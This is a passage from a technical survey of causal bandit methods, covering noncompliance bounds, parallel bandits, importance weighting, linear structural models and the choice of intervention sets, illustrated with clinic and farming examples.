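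The equations also become unreliable when assignment hardly affects take-up. If it moved take-up by 2 points instead of 50, a one-point error in the difference between recovery rates would shift the estimated effect by 50 points. Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, proposes an algorithm, BRACE, that assigns treatments at random and solves the equations only once the take-up rates are precise enough. Until then, it reports only that each treatment's mean reward lies between 0 and 1. In a simulation with weak take-up and nearly equal treatments, BRACE did not choose either treatment, while the other methods settled on the worse one in between one and seven of ten runs, Kallus's fixed schedule most often. This caution led to high regret on an easy problem, where the version of BRACE that chooses recommendations had a regret of 167 and a learner using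 the Actual rule had less than 1.

If precise estimation is the only goal, the learner can also adapt how often it makes each assignment. *Efficient Adaptive Experimentation with Noncompliance* (Oprescu, Cho and Kallus, 2025) shows that the learner should assign more patients to a treatment when patients can get it only by assignment and few of those assigned to it take it.

### The dual method for nonlinear rewards

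*Dual Instrumental Method for Confounded Kernelized Bandits* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) uses instruments for a different problem. The learner controls its action a, but a hidden factor e affects both the context c and the reward y = f(c, a) + e. For example, a conference may raise both air fares and ticket sales. Fuel costs change fares but affect sales only through fares, so they can serve as an instrument Z.

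If X stands for the context and action together, the instrument gives the equation E[Y | Z] = E[f(X) | Z]. When f is a curve, an average value of X is not enough to solve it, because the average of f(X) generally differs from f at the average X. A two-stage method would have to estimate the whole distribution of X for each value of Z. The dual method avoids this by introducing a second function, u, that searches for remaining errors in f:

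min over f, max over u: E[(f(X) − Y) u] − ½ E[u²].

If u depends only on Z, the best u for a given f is the average error at each value of Z, which is zero for the true f. But Gong and Zhang also let u depend on Y, which invalidates a step in their derivation that treats X and Y as unrelated once Z is known. Suppose Z and e are independent with mean 0 and equal variance, X = Z + e and Y = X + e. The true slope is 1, but ordinary regression gives 1.5. Since X = (Y + Z)/2, a function of Y and Z can reproduce every individual error, so the published formula also gives 1.5, while restricting u to functions of Z gives the true slope of 1.

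Gong and Zhang's algorithm refits f at the start of each epoch, using data from the previous epoch, and plays arms with lower estimated rewards less often. Its stated regret against the best arm in each context according to f is of order √(KdT) up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension of the function space. That bound relies on the flawed step, but the flaw may do little harm in practice. In their model, e adds the same amount to every arm's reward in a given context, so even a biased regression can rank the arms correctly if it is flexible enough.

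### What the data show without homogeneity

An instrument still limits the possible effect of treatment when compliance types respond differently. As with records of other people's choices, the learner can bound a drug's recovery rate by assuming that none, or all, of the patients who didn't take it would have recovered on it. Random assignment gives two such intervals for each drug, one from each assigned group, and the true rate must lie in both. In the clinic's trial, data from patients assigned to A put drug A's recovery rate between 40% and 70%, and data from those assigned to B put it between 10% and 90%, so the rate must be between 40% and 70%. The same reasoning puts drug B's rate between 43% and 63%. A could therefore be up to 27 points better than B or up to 23 points worse.

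*Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013; first published in 1994) shows how to find the tightest limits on the treatment effect when there are two treatments and two possible outcomes. It uses the same kind of linear program that gives limits from past records, but groups patients by compliance type instead of by the drug they took. Four compliance types and four possible responses to the drugs make 16 groups, and the limits are the smallest and largest effects possible with group sizes that reproduce the trial's results. *Universal Formulas for Treatment Effects from Noncompliance Data* (Balke and Pearl, 1996) gives these limits as formulas.

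For the clinic, this doesn't improve on the simple limits, but it can when some patients are defiers. Consider another trial.

| Out of 100 patients | Take A, recover | Take B, recover | Take B, don't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to A | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Assigned to B | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The simple lower limit for drug A is 30%, the share of people who take A and recover when assigned to it. The first row shows that at least another 50% take B when assigned to A and would not recover on B. Only 20% of people fail to recover when assigned to B, so at least 30% must be people from this second group who switch to A when assigned to B and recover. Adding the two separate groups shows that A must cure at least 60%.

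Unlike limits from records alone, limits from an instrument can show which treatment is better before play begins. Suppose 90% of patients are compliers, and A's cure rate among them is 20 percentage points higher than B's. Compliers then add 18 points to A's advantage across all patients. The remaining 10% can reduce that advantage by at most 10 points, so A's overall cure rate is at least 8 points higher than B's.

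Balke and Pearl's groups become too numerous when outcomes are continuous. *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) shows that tracking the share of each compliance type and its average outcome on each treatment is enough. A linear program still gives the limits on mean rewards, and the method also works with contexts.

They tested these limits on the International Stroke Trial, using a recovery score between 0 and 1. The mean score was 0.695 with aspirin and 0.620 without. They created confounding by selecting patients according to four rules and hiding some of the patients' characteristics. The limits from this data were 0.484 to 0.753 with aspirin and 0.591 to 0.651 without. These intervals overlap, but the upper limit without aspirin is below the true mean with aspirin. The regret of kl-UCB was 38.63 without the limits and 37.94 with limits from 300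 records. With limits from 9,650 records it was 0.07, about the regret from trying the worse option once. The learner sets the treatment directly in this test, so the method suits a learner that has data from an earlier trial with noncompliance and can now control what patients receive.

### Choosing the target

A clinic that will only ever recommend drugs needs to know only the effect of recommending each one. An ordinary bandit algorithm can learn this under the Chosen rule, without assuming homogeneity or using any data on what patients took. In the two-drug clinic, it would settle on recommending A, which would cure 58% of patients, more than giving either drug to everyone would.

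Della Penna's later paper describes an extreme case of this advantage. Each patient needs one of two treatments, and the clinician can see which, but the learner can't. Recommending that the clinician use their judgement earns a reward of 1 every time, while any fixed treatment earns 1/2. Influencing the clinician is therefore better than setting the treatment, and intervening on other upstream variables in a causal graph can have the same advantage.

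The effect of treatment matters more if the clinic expects to gain control over what patients receive. In another of Della Penna's simulations, the best recommendation gave a reward of 0.69, but the best treatment would have given 0.90 if the learner could have delivered it directly. Patients in the trial would benefit more if the learner learned about recommendations, while later patients would benefit more if it learned about treatments.

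Take-up can also change when the trial's results become known. Kallus points out that everyone might comply once there is enough evidence that a treatment works. In the two-drug clinic, such evidence could persuade the never-takers to accept drug A. The recovery rate among patients assigned to A would then fall from 58% to 46%.

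## The farmer's crop: learning about many interventions from one trial

If a learner knows which parts of a system affect which others, a single trial can provide evidence about many arms. Lattimore and colleagues give the example of a farmer who knows that her crop depends on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture, but doesn't know how. In each season she can control at most one of them. She can set the temperature with shades or heat lamps, add or remove the nutrient through her choice of fertiliser, or keep the soil wet or dry with irrigation or rain covers. Any factor she doesn't control varies with the weather, and she records its value at the end of the season along with the harvest.

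The farmer has seven arms: two settings for each of the three factors, and do(), which leaves everything alone. After a limited number of seasons she will choose one arm permanently, so simple regret measures her performance.

### The parallel bandit

Lattimore and colleagues call the general version a parallel bandit. It has N factors, each equal to 0 or 1, and the only arrows run from each factor to the reward. If the learner leaves factor i alone, that factor equals 1 with probability q_i, independently of the others. The reward is also 0 or 1, and the probability that it is 1 can depend on the factors in any way. The learner can set one factor to either value or do nothing, which gives 2N + 1 arms.

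No back-door path connects a factor to the reward, so seeing a value and setting it have the same effect on the expected reward:

E[Y | do(X_i = j)] = E[Y | X_i = j].

Suppose the farmer leaves everything alone and the season turns out warm, with poor soil and plenty of rain. The harvest then counts as a trial of three arms: heating, removing the nutrient and irrigating. With 50 factors, each season the farmer leaves alone counts as a trial of 50 arms.

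This works only if the factors are independent. If rainy seasons also tend to be cool, the harvests from wet seasons partly reflect the cool weather, and the farmer has to adjust for temperature before she can judge irrigation.

### Counting the rare values

The farmer learns little about rare conditions if she doesn't intervene. In a desert, for example, she has to irrigate to find out how wet soil affects her crop. The difficulty of a parallel bandit therefore depends on how many factors have a rare value and how rare those values are.

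Lattimore and colleagues combine the two in a single number, m(q), the smallest whole number τ ≥ 2 for which at most τ factors have a value with probability below 1/τ. Suppose 10 of 50 factors have a value that occurs 5% of the time, and the other 40 are evenly balanced. Then m(q) is 10, because exactly ten factors have a value with probability below 1/10. If the rarer value occurred 15% of the time, m(q) would be 7, because no factor would have a value with probability below 1/7. m(q) ranges from 2, when every factor is balanced, to N, when every factor always takes the same value.

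### Half the seasons watching, half testing

The learner doesn't need to know the probabilities q_i in advance. With T rounds, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Play do() for T/2 rounds and record all the factors and the reward.
2. For each setting of each factor, compute the average reward in the rounds where that setting occurred, and the share of rounds in which it did.
3. Use these shares to estimate m(q), and list the settings that occurred in at most 1/m(q) of the rounds.
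4. Divide the other T/2 rounds equally among the listed settings, and replace their averages with the results of these trials.
5. Recommend the arm with the highest average.

Suppose 48 of 50 factors are balanced and the other two almost never equal 1, so that m(q) = 2. With 400 rounds, the learner observes without intervening for 200 and sees each value of each balanced factor about 100 times. It then sets each rare factor to 1 in 100 of the remaining rounds. Every arm therefore has about 100 results or more. Spreading 400 trials evenly over 101 unrelated arms would give about four results for each.

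An average of 100 results has a fifth of the standard error of an average of four. This matches the factor of √(N/m) = √(50/2) = 5 that the theory predicts. The learner that treats the arms as unrelated would need about 25 times as many rounds to reach the same precision.

### Why the regret falls from √(N/T) to √(m/T)

The upper bound follows from the same count. A setting that is not on the list occurs in at least about 1/m of the watched rounds, and about m listed settings share the remaining T/2 rounds. Allowing for errors in the estimate of m(q), Lattimore and colleagues show that with high probability every arm has at least T/(4m) results. If all the averages are within ε of the true means, the recommended arm can be at most 2ε worse than the best. Working out ε gives a simple regret of at most

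6m/T + √((32m/T) log(NT/m)).

The logarithm appears because all 2N + 1 averages must be accurate at once. Algorithms that ignore the graph have a simple regret of at least order √(N/T) in the worst case, so using the graph replaces N with m, up to the logarithm. However, the bound's constants are large. For N = 50 and m = 2, it falls below 0.3 only after about 8,800 rounds.

The lower bound shows that no other strategy can do much better. Its proof compares a problem in which the success rate is one half whatever the factors are with m alternatives. In each alternative, a different factor has a rare value that raises the success rate by ε. The learner can tell an alternative from the original problem only in rounds where that rare value occurs. Without intervention, each rare value occurs in at most T/m rounds, and the learner has only T interventions to divide among the m factors, so at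 least half of the factors have no more than about 3T/m such rounds. If ε is around √(m/(18T)), this is too few to detect the difference reliably, so in at least one alternative the learner often recommends a wrong arm and loses about ε.

The algorithm leaves the crop alone in half of the seasons, so its cumulative regret against the best arm grows in proportion to T unless leaving the crop alone is the best choice.

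### Ignoring the rewards when allocating trials

Lattimore and colleagues compared their algorithm with successive rejects, an ordinary method that drops the arm with the lowest average after each phase. In their simulations, only the first factor affected the reward. The first m factors always equalled 0 unless the learner intervened, and the rest were equally likely to be 0 or 1. Setting the first factor to 1 gave a success rate of 1/2 + ε, and every other arm gave 1/2. They averaged each result over 10,000 simulations.

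With 50 factors, m = 2 and ε = 0.3, the regret of both methods eventually fell exponentially with the number of rounds, but the causal algorithm's fell faster. The causal algorithm could also find the best arm when ε was about √(N/(8T)), just too small for a standard method to detect.

As m increased, the causal algorithm's regret grew roughly like √m, while successive rejects was unaffected because it doesn't use the graph. When m came close to N, successive rejects did better. With m = N = 50, every observed round has the same settings, so the causal algorithm learns nothing from these rounds about the 50 settings that never occur naturally. It then tests each of those 50 T/100 times, even the ones that do badly, whereas successive rejects moves its trials towards the promising arms.

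Causal methods can avoid this weakness. Lattimore and colleagues suggest eliminating arms during the second half as soon as the results show that they cannot be best. That wouldn't improve the worst-case rate, but it would save trials in problems like this one.

### Reweighting trials in general graphs

In a graph where the variables affect each other, the learner should use trials of one intervention to estimate others, as well as dividing its rounds between watching and testing rare settings. Suppose X₁ to X_N form a chain that ends at the reward. X₁ is naturally 0, and each later variable copies the one before it. If the learner only watches, it sees the reward only when every variable is 0. But setting X₁ to 1 sets all the others to 1 too, so a single trial shows the reward for every arm do(Xᵢ = 1).

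Lattimore and colleagues do this with importance weighting, which works like the inverse-propensity weighting of a click log. The arm affects the reward only through the reward parents, the variables with arrows directly into the reward. The learner can therefore use a trial of one arm to help estimate the reward of any other arm that could have produced the same parent values. It gives the trial more weight if the other arm produces those values more often.

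For example, suppose soil moisture is the only reward parent. Irrigation leaves the soil wet in 80% of seasons and drainage leaves it wet in 20%. The farmer tries them equally often, so half of her seasons are wet. To estimate the reward from irrigation, she weights all the wet seasons by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and all the dry ones by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, including the seasons in which she used drainage. If the crop succeeds in 70% of wet seasons and 30% of dry ones, the estimate is on average

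0.5 × 1.6 × 70% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 30% = 62%,

which is the true success rate under irrigation, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%.

In general, the learner draws each arm a with a fixed probability η_a. Let P(z | a) be the probability that arm a gives the reward parents the values z, and Q(z) the corresponding probability under the whole mix of arms. The estimate for arm a is

μ̂(a) = (1/T) Σ_t Y_t R_a(z_t), where R_a(z) = P(z | a) / Q(z),

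except that the sum leaves out rounds in which R_a(z_t) exceeds a cut-off. Without the cut-off, a few rounds can dominate an estimate. If an arm produces some combination of values in 10% of its rounds but the mix produces it in only 0.1%, each such round has a weight of 100. Leaving these rounds out makes the estimate too low by at most 10 percentage points, and makes it much more stable.

The difficulty of the problem is now m(η), the largest average weight that any arm has on its own rounds. In the irrigation example, this is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36. If the farmer used only irrigated seasons to judge irrigation and only drained ones to judge drainage, m(η) would be 2, so using both kinds of season to judge each treatment reduces the number of trials needed by about a third. The simple regret is at most of order √(m(η) log(T|A|) / T), where |A| is the number of arms.

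Before the first round, the learner can choose the mix that minimises m(η), a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. In the copying chain, the best mix sets X₁ to 1 half the time and does nothing the other half, which gives m(η) = 2 however long the chain is. With the best mix, m(η) is never more than the number of arms, and in a parallel bandit it is at most 2m(q). Having the schedule in advance also helps an experimenter who can't revise the plan after every trial.

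### What the learner has to know in advance

These weights require P(z | a) for every arm. Before harvesting anything, the farmer would have to know how often each arm produces each combination of temperature, nutrient and moisture. She might get this from old soil and weather records that contain everything except the yields. But in many problems, learning how an intervention affects the variables that drive the reward takes most of the effort. Lattimore and colleagues call the assumption that P(z | a) is known "somewhat limiting".

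They add that their analysis also covers graphs with hidden variables when these distributions are known. That is true only if the learner can see all the reward parents. In the two-machine casino, drunkenness and the blinking lights are reward parents that nobody recorded. A learner that saw only the machine would treat a player's free choice of M1 as a trial of do(M1), even though players win 15% of the time when they choose M1 freely and 30% under do(M1).

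The assumption matters for cumulative regret too. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) reports that Lu and colleagues proved a bound of order √(kⁿT), up to logarithms, in 2020 for a learner that knows P(z | a). Here n is the number of parents of the reward, and each parent has k values. The bound is a large improvement if thousands of arms act through two or three reward parents, but it doesn't help the farmer, because her three factors have eight combinations and she has only seven arms.

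A learner can sometimes estimate everything from its own trials. In *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026), every arm sets the same variable X, which affects the reward only through a variable Z that the learner sees afterwards. The mean reward of an arm is then

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_z P(z | do(x)) E[Y | z, do(x)],

and the last factor is the same for every x. The learner estimates how often each arm produces each value of Z from that arm's own trials, and estimates the reward for each value of Z from all trials together. A hidden common cause of X and the reward does no harm, because the learner sets X itself.

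### Learning every mechanism

Yabe, Hatano and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Bandits with Propagating Inference*, dropped the assumption for any known graph of observed binary variables. Their learner can also choose interventions that set several variables at once. It estimates each variable's mechanism, which is the probability that the variable equals 1 for each combination of its parents' values. It then multiplies the mechanisms together, as in the truncated factorisation, to estimate the expected reward of every intervention, including those it has never tried.

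The learner needs enough examples of each combination of the parents' values, which is difficult because it may not be able to set the parents directly.

1. Work through the graph from causes to effects. For each combination of a variable's parents, use the mechanisms estimated so far to find the intervention most likely to produce it. Try that intervention a fixed number of times. This takes a third of the rounds.
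2. Repeat the same trials in another third.
3. Compute the mix of interventions that minimises the worst error in the predicted rewards, and draw the last third of the trials from it.
4. Estimate the mechanisms from the last two thirds, and recommend the intervention with the highest predicted reward.

Errors in estimating early mechanisms carry over into the predictions for later ones. To limit this, the learner sets very small probabilities to zero, because it can't estimate them accurately in relative terms and they contribute little to the reward.

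The simple regret is at most of order √(max(γ*, N) log(|A|T) / T), where γ* plays the same role as m. γ* is at most N times the total number of parent combinations in the graph. If there are 20 binary variables, including the reward, and each has at most two parents, that total is at most 80 and γ* is at most 1,600. Each of the 19 variables other than the reward can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone, which gives 3^19 possible interventions. A learner that treated these as separate arms would need more than a billion rounds to try each one once.

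The advantage disappears when there are few interventions. If the learner can set only one of the 19 variables at a time, it has 39 arms. The general limit on γ* is then 780, so the guarantee may be worse than the ordinary one. The method also needs every variable to have few parents. If 50 factors directly affect a crop's yield, the yield alone has 2^50 parent combinations, and step 1 would need trials for each. If the learner already knows all the mechanisms except the reward's, the bound reduces to the earlier one for importance weighting.

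*Learning Good Interventions in Causal Graphs via Covering* (2023) obtains better simple-regret guarantees and extends them to graphs with unobserved variables. It leaves lower bounds for general graphs open, so it isn't known how far these methods are from the best possible.

### Hidden causes

Even when some common causes are hidden, a learner can estimate an intervention's effect by observing the system, provided the effect is identifiable from the graph. Maiti, Nair and Sinha used this in 2022 to extend the parallel-bandit strategy to graphs with hidden variables, for interventions on one variable at a time. The learner observes for half of its rounds, estimates every arm with the identification formula, and then tests the arms whose estimates are poor. In *Confounded Budgeted Causal Bandits* (2024), Jamshidi, Etesami and Kiyavash extend the method further and say they correct errors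 in the earlier proofs that affect the validity of the published bounds.

Jamshidi and colleagues give a simple condition under which watching is enough to identify the effect of setting X: no path made only of double-headed arrows may connect X to one of its children. The casino fails the condition because a double-headed arrow connects the choice of machine to its child, the reward. The clinic with a blood marker meets it because the drug's only child is the marker, and the double-headed arrow connects the drug to recovery.

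Hidden causes make observation less efficient even when the effect is identified. To calculate an arm's effective frequency in the bound, the method takes the probability of seeing the arm's value together with the least common combination of values of certain related variables, and raises it to the power k. Here k is the number of variables connected to X by paths of double-headed arrows, including X itself. If the probability is 10% and k is 3, the learner has to treat the arm like one that occurs once in a thousand rounds. The learner may therefore need to run separate trials even for a moderately common setting.

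### When trials cost more than watching

The farmer can watch her crop for almost nothing, but heat lamps are expensive. In the model of Jamshidi and colleagues, a round of watching costs 1, each intervention has its own cost, and the learner has a budget B. The learner spends half of the budget on watching and the rest on testing the arms it has seen too rarely.

The definition of "too rarely" now depends on cost. The new difficulty measure, n(q), is the smallest τ for which the arms with an effective frequency below 1/τ have a total cost of at most τ. For a parallel bandit in which every cost is 1, n(q) equals m(q), and the simple regret is at most of order √((n(q)/B) log(NB/n(q))).

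Suppose two of 50 factors have a value that occurs 2% of the time, and the rest are balanced. If an intervention costs 10, the two rare arms together cost 20, so n(q) = 20 and the learner tests them. If an intervention costs 30, n(q) = 50 and a frequency of 2% no longer counts as rare. The learner then does better to keep watching, because with a budget of 1,500 it could see each rare value about 30 times by watching 1,500 seasons, but could test each only 25 times.

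Jamshidi and colleagues simulated this graph with intervention costs between 2 and 5, and averaged the results over 100 runs. Simple regret fell to zero faster with their method than with the original parallel-bandit algorithm or an earlier method for equal costs. Their method also did better in a graph with seven variables and open back-door paths.

For cumulative regret, costs change which arm is best. An arm that succeeds 60% of the time at a cost of 3 brings 60 successes from a budget of 300, while one that succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 1 brings 120. Jamshidi and colleagues therefore measure regret against the arm with the highest reward per unit of cost. Their regret bound for an upper-confidence-bound algorithm grows logarithmically with the budget. But the published algorithm plays the arm with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward, without dividing by its cost.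 In this example it would settle on the expensive arm and its regret would grow in proportion to the budget, so the bound makes sense only if the algorithm divides by cost.

### More than a million combined interventions

The interventions described so far fix a variable's value, whereas a soft intervention changes how a variable responds to its parents. For example, a website that installs a new program for predicting clicks changes how its advertisements respond to users' searches, but the advertisements still depend on those searches. Yabe and colleagues show that adding switches to the graph as extra parents turns a choice among a few soft interventions into a choice among ordinary ones.

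If the learner can apply a soft intervention to any subset of N variables, it has 2^N arms, which is more than a million for N = 20. *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models* (Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) avoids estimating each arm separately by assuming that every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus a constant and some independent noise. Each variable has one set of weights when the learner leaves it alone and another when the learner intervenes on it, so the learner only has to estimate 2N sets of weights, or 40 for N = 20.

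Suppose soil nutrients affect root growth, which affects the yield. The nutrient level averages 1, or 2 with fertiliser. Root growth is 0.5 times the nutrient level, or 0.8 times with a seed treatment. The yield is twice the root growth.

| | Average yield |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Fertiliser | 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Seed treatment | 1 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 |
| Both | 2 × 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 |

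A learner that has tried each measure separately knows all the weights, so it can predict the yield from using both. The combined gain is 2.2, more than the sum of the separate gains of 1.0 and 0.6, because the measures multiply each other's effect. In a larger graph, the expected reward is a sum over all causal paths that lead to it, and each path contributes a starting constant times the product of the weights along it. These products make the reward nonlinear in the unknown weights, so a standard algorithm for linear bandits, which assumes linearity, doesn't apply.

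The algorithm, LinSEM-UCB, fits two linear regressions for every variable. One uses the rounds in which the learner intervened on that variable, and the other uses the rounds in which it didn't, regardless of its interventions on other variables. Every round therefore improves N regressions, one for each variable. The learner builds a confidence region around each regression's weights. For each combination of interventions, it computes the highest expected reward possible with weights in these regions, then plays the combination with the highest value.

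If d is the largest number of parents of any variable and L is the length of the longest causal path, the cumulative regret against the best combination is at most of order d^(L+1/2) √(NT), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 3, L = 4 and N = 20 variables, the factor in front of √T is about 630. Treating every combination as a separate arm would give a factor of √(2^20) = 1,024, so the gain is small. With 40 variables, the factor is about 890, compared with about one million for separate arms.

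The method relies on strong assumptions. The graph has to be right, the mechanisms have to be linear, and no hidden cause may affect two variables, because that would bias the regressions. The logarithmic factors left out of the bound also grow with the length of the paths. In the example with 20 variables, the full bound after 10,000 rounds is far larger than the most the learner could lose. The method also does not save computing time, because it still calculates a confidence bound for each of the 2^N combinations in every round.

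Varıcı and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d^(L/2−2) √T, so some growth with path length is unavoidable. This is because a small difference in one weight early in the graph can grow at each later step and greatly change the reward. *Robust Causal Bandits for Linear Models* (2023) studies the same 2^N arms when the system fluctuates over time, and measures regret against someone who knows the fluctuations.

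### Curved mechanisms and graded interventions

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Bandits with General Causal Models and Interventions*, do not assume that the mechanisms are linear or that the learner can only choose whether to intervene. The learner can choose how strongly to intervene on each variable, such as how much fertiliser to use, so there may be infinitely many arms. The mechanisms can be any functions from a known class, provided that a small change in a variable's parents never causes a very large change in the variable.

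The regret depends on how complicated this class is, which Yan and colleagues measure by its eluder dimension and its covering number. The eluder dimension is roughly the largest number of inputs a learner can try in sequence without being able to predict any result from the earlier ones. For straight lines it is about two, because two points determine a line. The covering number is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is close to at least one of them. The following table gives the resulting bounds on cumulative regret, omitting logarithms and a factor for how steep the mechanisms are.

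| Mechanisms | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d^L √T | d^(L/2−1) √T |
| Quadratic | d^(L+1) √T | √T |
| Neural network of width s | d^(L−1) √(sT) | d^(L/2−1) √T |

The number of variables now appears only in a logarithmic term whose influence fades as T grows. For linear mechanisms with d = 3, L = 4 and 40 variables, the factor in front of √T falls from about 890 to 81. The corresponding factor in the lower bound is 3, so Yan and colleagues' upper and lower bounds are still far apart.

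All these bounds depend on the shape of the graph. A hundred variables with two parents each and short paths are easier to learn about than ten variables in a long, densely connected chain. Finding the best intervention can still be computationally hard, because the learner has to search over all the functions that fit the data.

### Choosing trials for what they reveal

Most of these methods either fix their trials without looking at the rewards or play the arm with the highest confidence bound. Neither approach directly estimates how much a trial would reveal about which arm is best. Elahi and colleagues estimate this with information-directed sampling. They assume that the graph is known and has no hidden common causes, but that the mechanisms are unknown. The learner may observe some context before it acts, and some variables, such as a patient's age, may be impossible to set. They first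 remove the arms that, according to the graph, can never be uniquely best.

The learner keeps a probability distribution over every row of every mechanism. After each round it updates the rows that the round provided evidence about, and skips the variables it had set itself. It then computes two quantities for each arm: the expected loss from playing it now, and the expected reduction in uncertainty about which arm is best. It chooses the probabilities of playing each arm so as to minimise

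(expected loss)² / (expected information).

Suppose one arm has an expected loss of 0.1 and provides 0.02 units of information, and another has an expected loss of 0.2 and provides 0.2 units. Their ratios of squared loss to information are 0.5 and 0.2. The ratio is lowest when the learner plays the second arm 78% of the time and the first arm otherwise, even though the second arm loses more in the current round. Minimizing the ratio never requires mixing more than two arms.

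This way of choosing also shows when observing without intervening is wasteful. If X affects the reward and is rarely 0, the do() arm produces the most natural data but provides little information about do(X = 0). Setting X to 0 may reveal much more about which arm is best.

If the learner could compute both quantities exactly, its cumulative regret, averaged over its initial beliefs, would be at most

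√(½ |A| T H).

H is the entropy of those beliefs about which arm is best, or about which policy is best if there is a context. Without a context, H is at most log |A|.

The factor |A| is the same as for unrelated arms, so the guarantee doesn't show any gain from sharing data between arms. No proof could remove this factor for all graphs, because the graph with a single arrow is the ordinary K-armed bandit, whose worst-case regret is of order √(KT).

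The graph can still lower H. In one example, age affects both the treatment and the outcome, and the three arms are giving the treatment, withholding it, and letting people choose as usual. With uniform initial beliefs about every mechanism, the third arm has only about an 8% probability of being best, because people's usual choices would have to suit their ages particularly well. The other two have about 46% each. This lowers the regret bound by about 9%, from 1.28√T to 1.17√T. The reduction comes only from the initial beliefs, and the bound doesn't reflect the benefit of learning about several arms from each trial.

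Elahi and colleagues simulated three graphs, with three, four and nine arms, and ran each method 500 times for 2,000 or 5,000 rounds. Thompson sampling with shared mechanisms had lower cumulative regret than UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling, which both learned about each arm separately. It also beat a method that combined separate and shared estimates by inverse-variance weighting, much like the learner in the four-machine casino. Information-directed sampling did better still. Each graph had only one set of true mechanisms, so the 500 runs show how luck during play affects the results, but not how much the gain from sharing varies between systems.

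In practice, the learner must estimate the loss and the information from random draws, and Elahi and colleagues used 1,000 draws per round. With that many draws, their theorem allows the information estimates to be off by between 1.39 and 3.82 units, but the reward of a single trial can never provide more than 0.69 units. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't explain the good results, which came from using the estimates as if they were exact.

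## Choosing which variables to intervene on

A learner that can set several variables at once soon has more arms than it can try. It can share data between arms, and it can also use the causal graph to discard some of them before the first round. Lee and Bareinboim (2018), in *Structural Causal Bandits*, study a learner that can set any subset of the observed variables except the reward. With n such binary variables, it has 3^n arms, because each variable can be set to 0, set to 1 or left alone. The learner knows the graph, including which variables share hidden causes, but not the mechanisms. Lee and Bareinboim measure cumulative regret against the best of all these arms.

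A learner that sets every variable in every round never tries the arms that leave some variables alone, and the best arm may be one of those.

### When more control is worse

Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example with a hidden fair coin, U, which we can illustrate with a drug cabinet. Let U be a patient's type. Half of a clinic's patients are type 0 and are cured only by drug 1, and half are type 1 and are cured only by drug 0. The clinician can see the type, but nobody records it. The labels in the cabinet are equally likely to be correct (Z = 1) or swapped (Z = 0). The clinician picks the drug labelled as the cure for the patient's type, so the patient gets drug X = Z xor U, where xor is the exclusive-or. The patient recovers if the drug suits the type, so Y = X xor U.

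| Intervention | Type 0 | Type 1 | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | gets drug 1, recovers | gets drug 0, recovers | 100% |
| Z = 0 | gets drug 0, stays ill | gets drug 1, stays ill | 0% |
| X = 1, whatever Z is | recovers | stays ill | 50% |
| X = 0, whatever Z is | stays ill | recovers | 50% |
| None | recovers if the labels are correct | recovers if the labels are correct | 50% |

A learner that only corrects the labels cures every patient. If it also chooses the drug, its choice replaces the clinician's and no longer depends on the patient's type, so only half recover. A learner that always sets both variables has four arms, each with a 50% recovery rate, so more data can't help it. Its regret after 10,000 patients is 5,000.

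The graph has arrows from Z to X and from X to Y, and a double-headed arrow between X and Y. A trial in which patients may refuse their assigned drug has the same graph, with the assignment as Z.

But setting Z isn't always best in this graph. Bareinboim and colleagues change only the last equation, to Y = X + U. Setting X to 1 then gives an average reward of 1.5, while setting Z to either value gives 1. The learner therefore has to try both variables but can still discard five of its nine arms.

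### Redundant and dominated interventions

Four of those five arms set both variables. Once the learner has set X, also setting Z makes no difference to the reward, by rule 3 of the do-calculus. Lee and Bareinboim call a set of variables a minimal intervention set if no smaller subset gives the same expected reward in every model that fits the graph. A set is minimal if each member has a directed path to the reward that avoids the other members. Z has no such path when X is in the set, so the set containing both is not minimal. This check does not depend on hidden causes.

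The fifth arm is to do nothing. Z and Y have no common cause, so the expected reward without intervention is

E[Y] = P(Z = 0) E[Y | do(Z = 0)] + P(Z = 1) E[Y | do(Z = 1)].

An average can't exceed the larger of the two values it combines, so the better setting of Z is always at least as good as doing nothing.

A minimal intervention set is possibly optimal if, in at least one model that fits the graph, its best setting is strictly better than the best setting of every other minimal set. Which sets qualify depends on the hidden causes. For the chain Z → X → Y, Lee and Bareinboim find the following.

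| Hidden common causes | Possibly-optimal sets |
|---|---|
| None | {X} |
| Of Z and Y | nothing, {X} |
| Of X and Y | {Z}, {X} |
| Of Z and Y, and of X and Y | nothing, {Z}, {X} |

Intervening on nothing can be the best arm. Suppose a fair coin U is a hidden cause of Z and Y, with Z = 1 − U, X = Z and Y = X xor U. The reward Y is always 1 if the learner doesn't intervene, but averages only 1/2 if the learner sets X or Z.

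If the reward shares no hidden common cause with any of its ancestors, the only possibly-optimal set is the set of all the reward's parents. Any other intervention leaves some parents to vary, so its expected reward is an average over their values, and setting all the parents to their best combination does at least as well. Pruning to this set can still leave too many arms. If 50 binary factors affect a crop directly and a farmer can set any combination of them, pruning reduces 3^50 arms to 2^50.

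### Finding the sets by hand

For larger graphs, Lee and Bareinboim give a procedure that looks for the part of the graph where hidden causes influence the reward.

1. Keep only the reward and its ancestors, and start a territory that contains just the reward.
2. Add every variable that a path of double-headed arrows connects to a member of the territory.
3. Add every descendant of a member.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The border consists of the variables outside the territory with arrows into it.

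Inside the territory, hidden causes may correlate several variables with the reward, as the patient's type correlated the drug with the recovery. In some model that fits the graph, any intervention there lowers the expected reward by breaking this correlation. No hidden cause links the territory to the variables outside it, so fixing the border variables at their best values loses no reward.

One of their graphs has five variables besides the reward Y. The arrows are S → W, W → Y, Z → X, T → X, X → Y and T → Y. Double-headed arrows join Z to Y and W to X.

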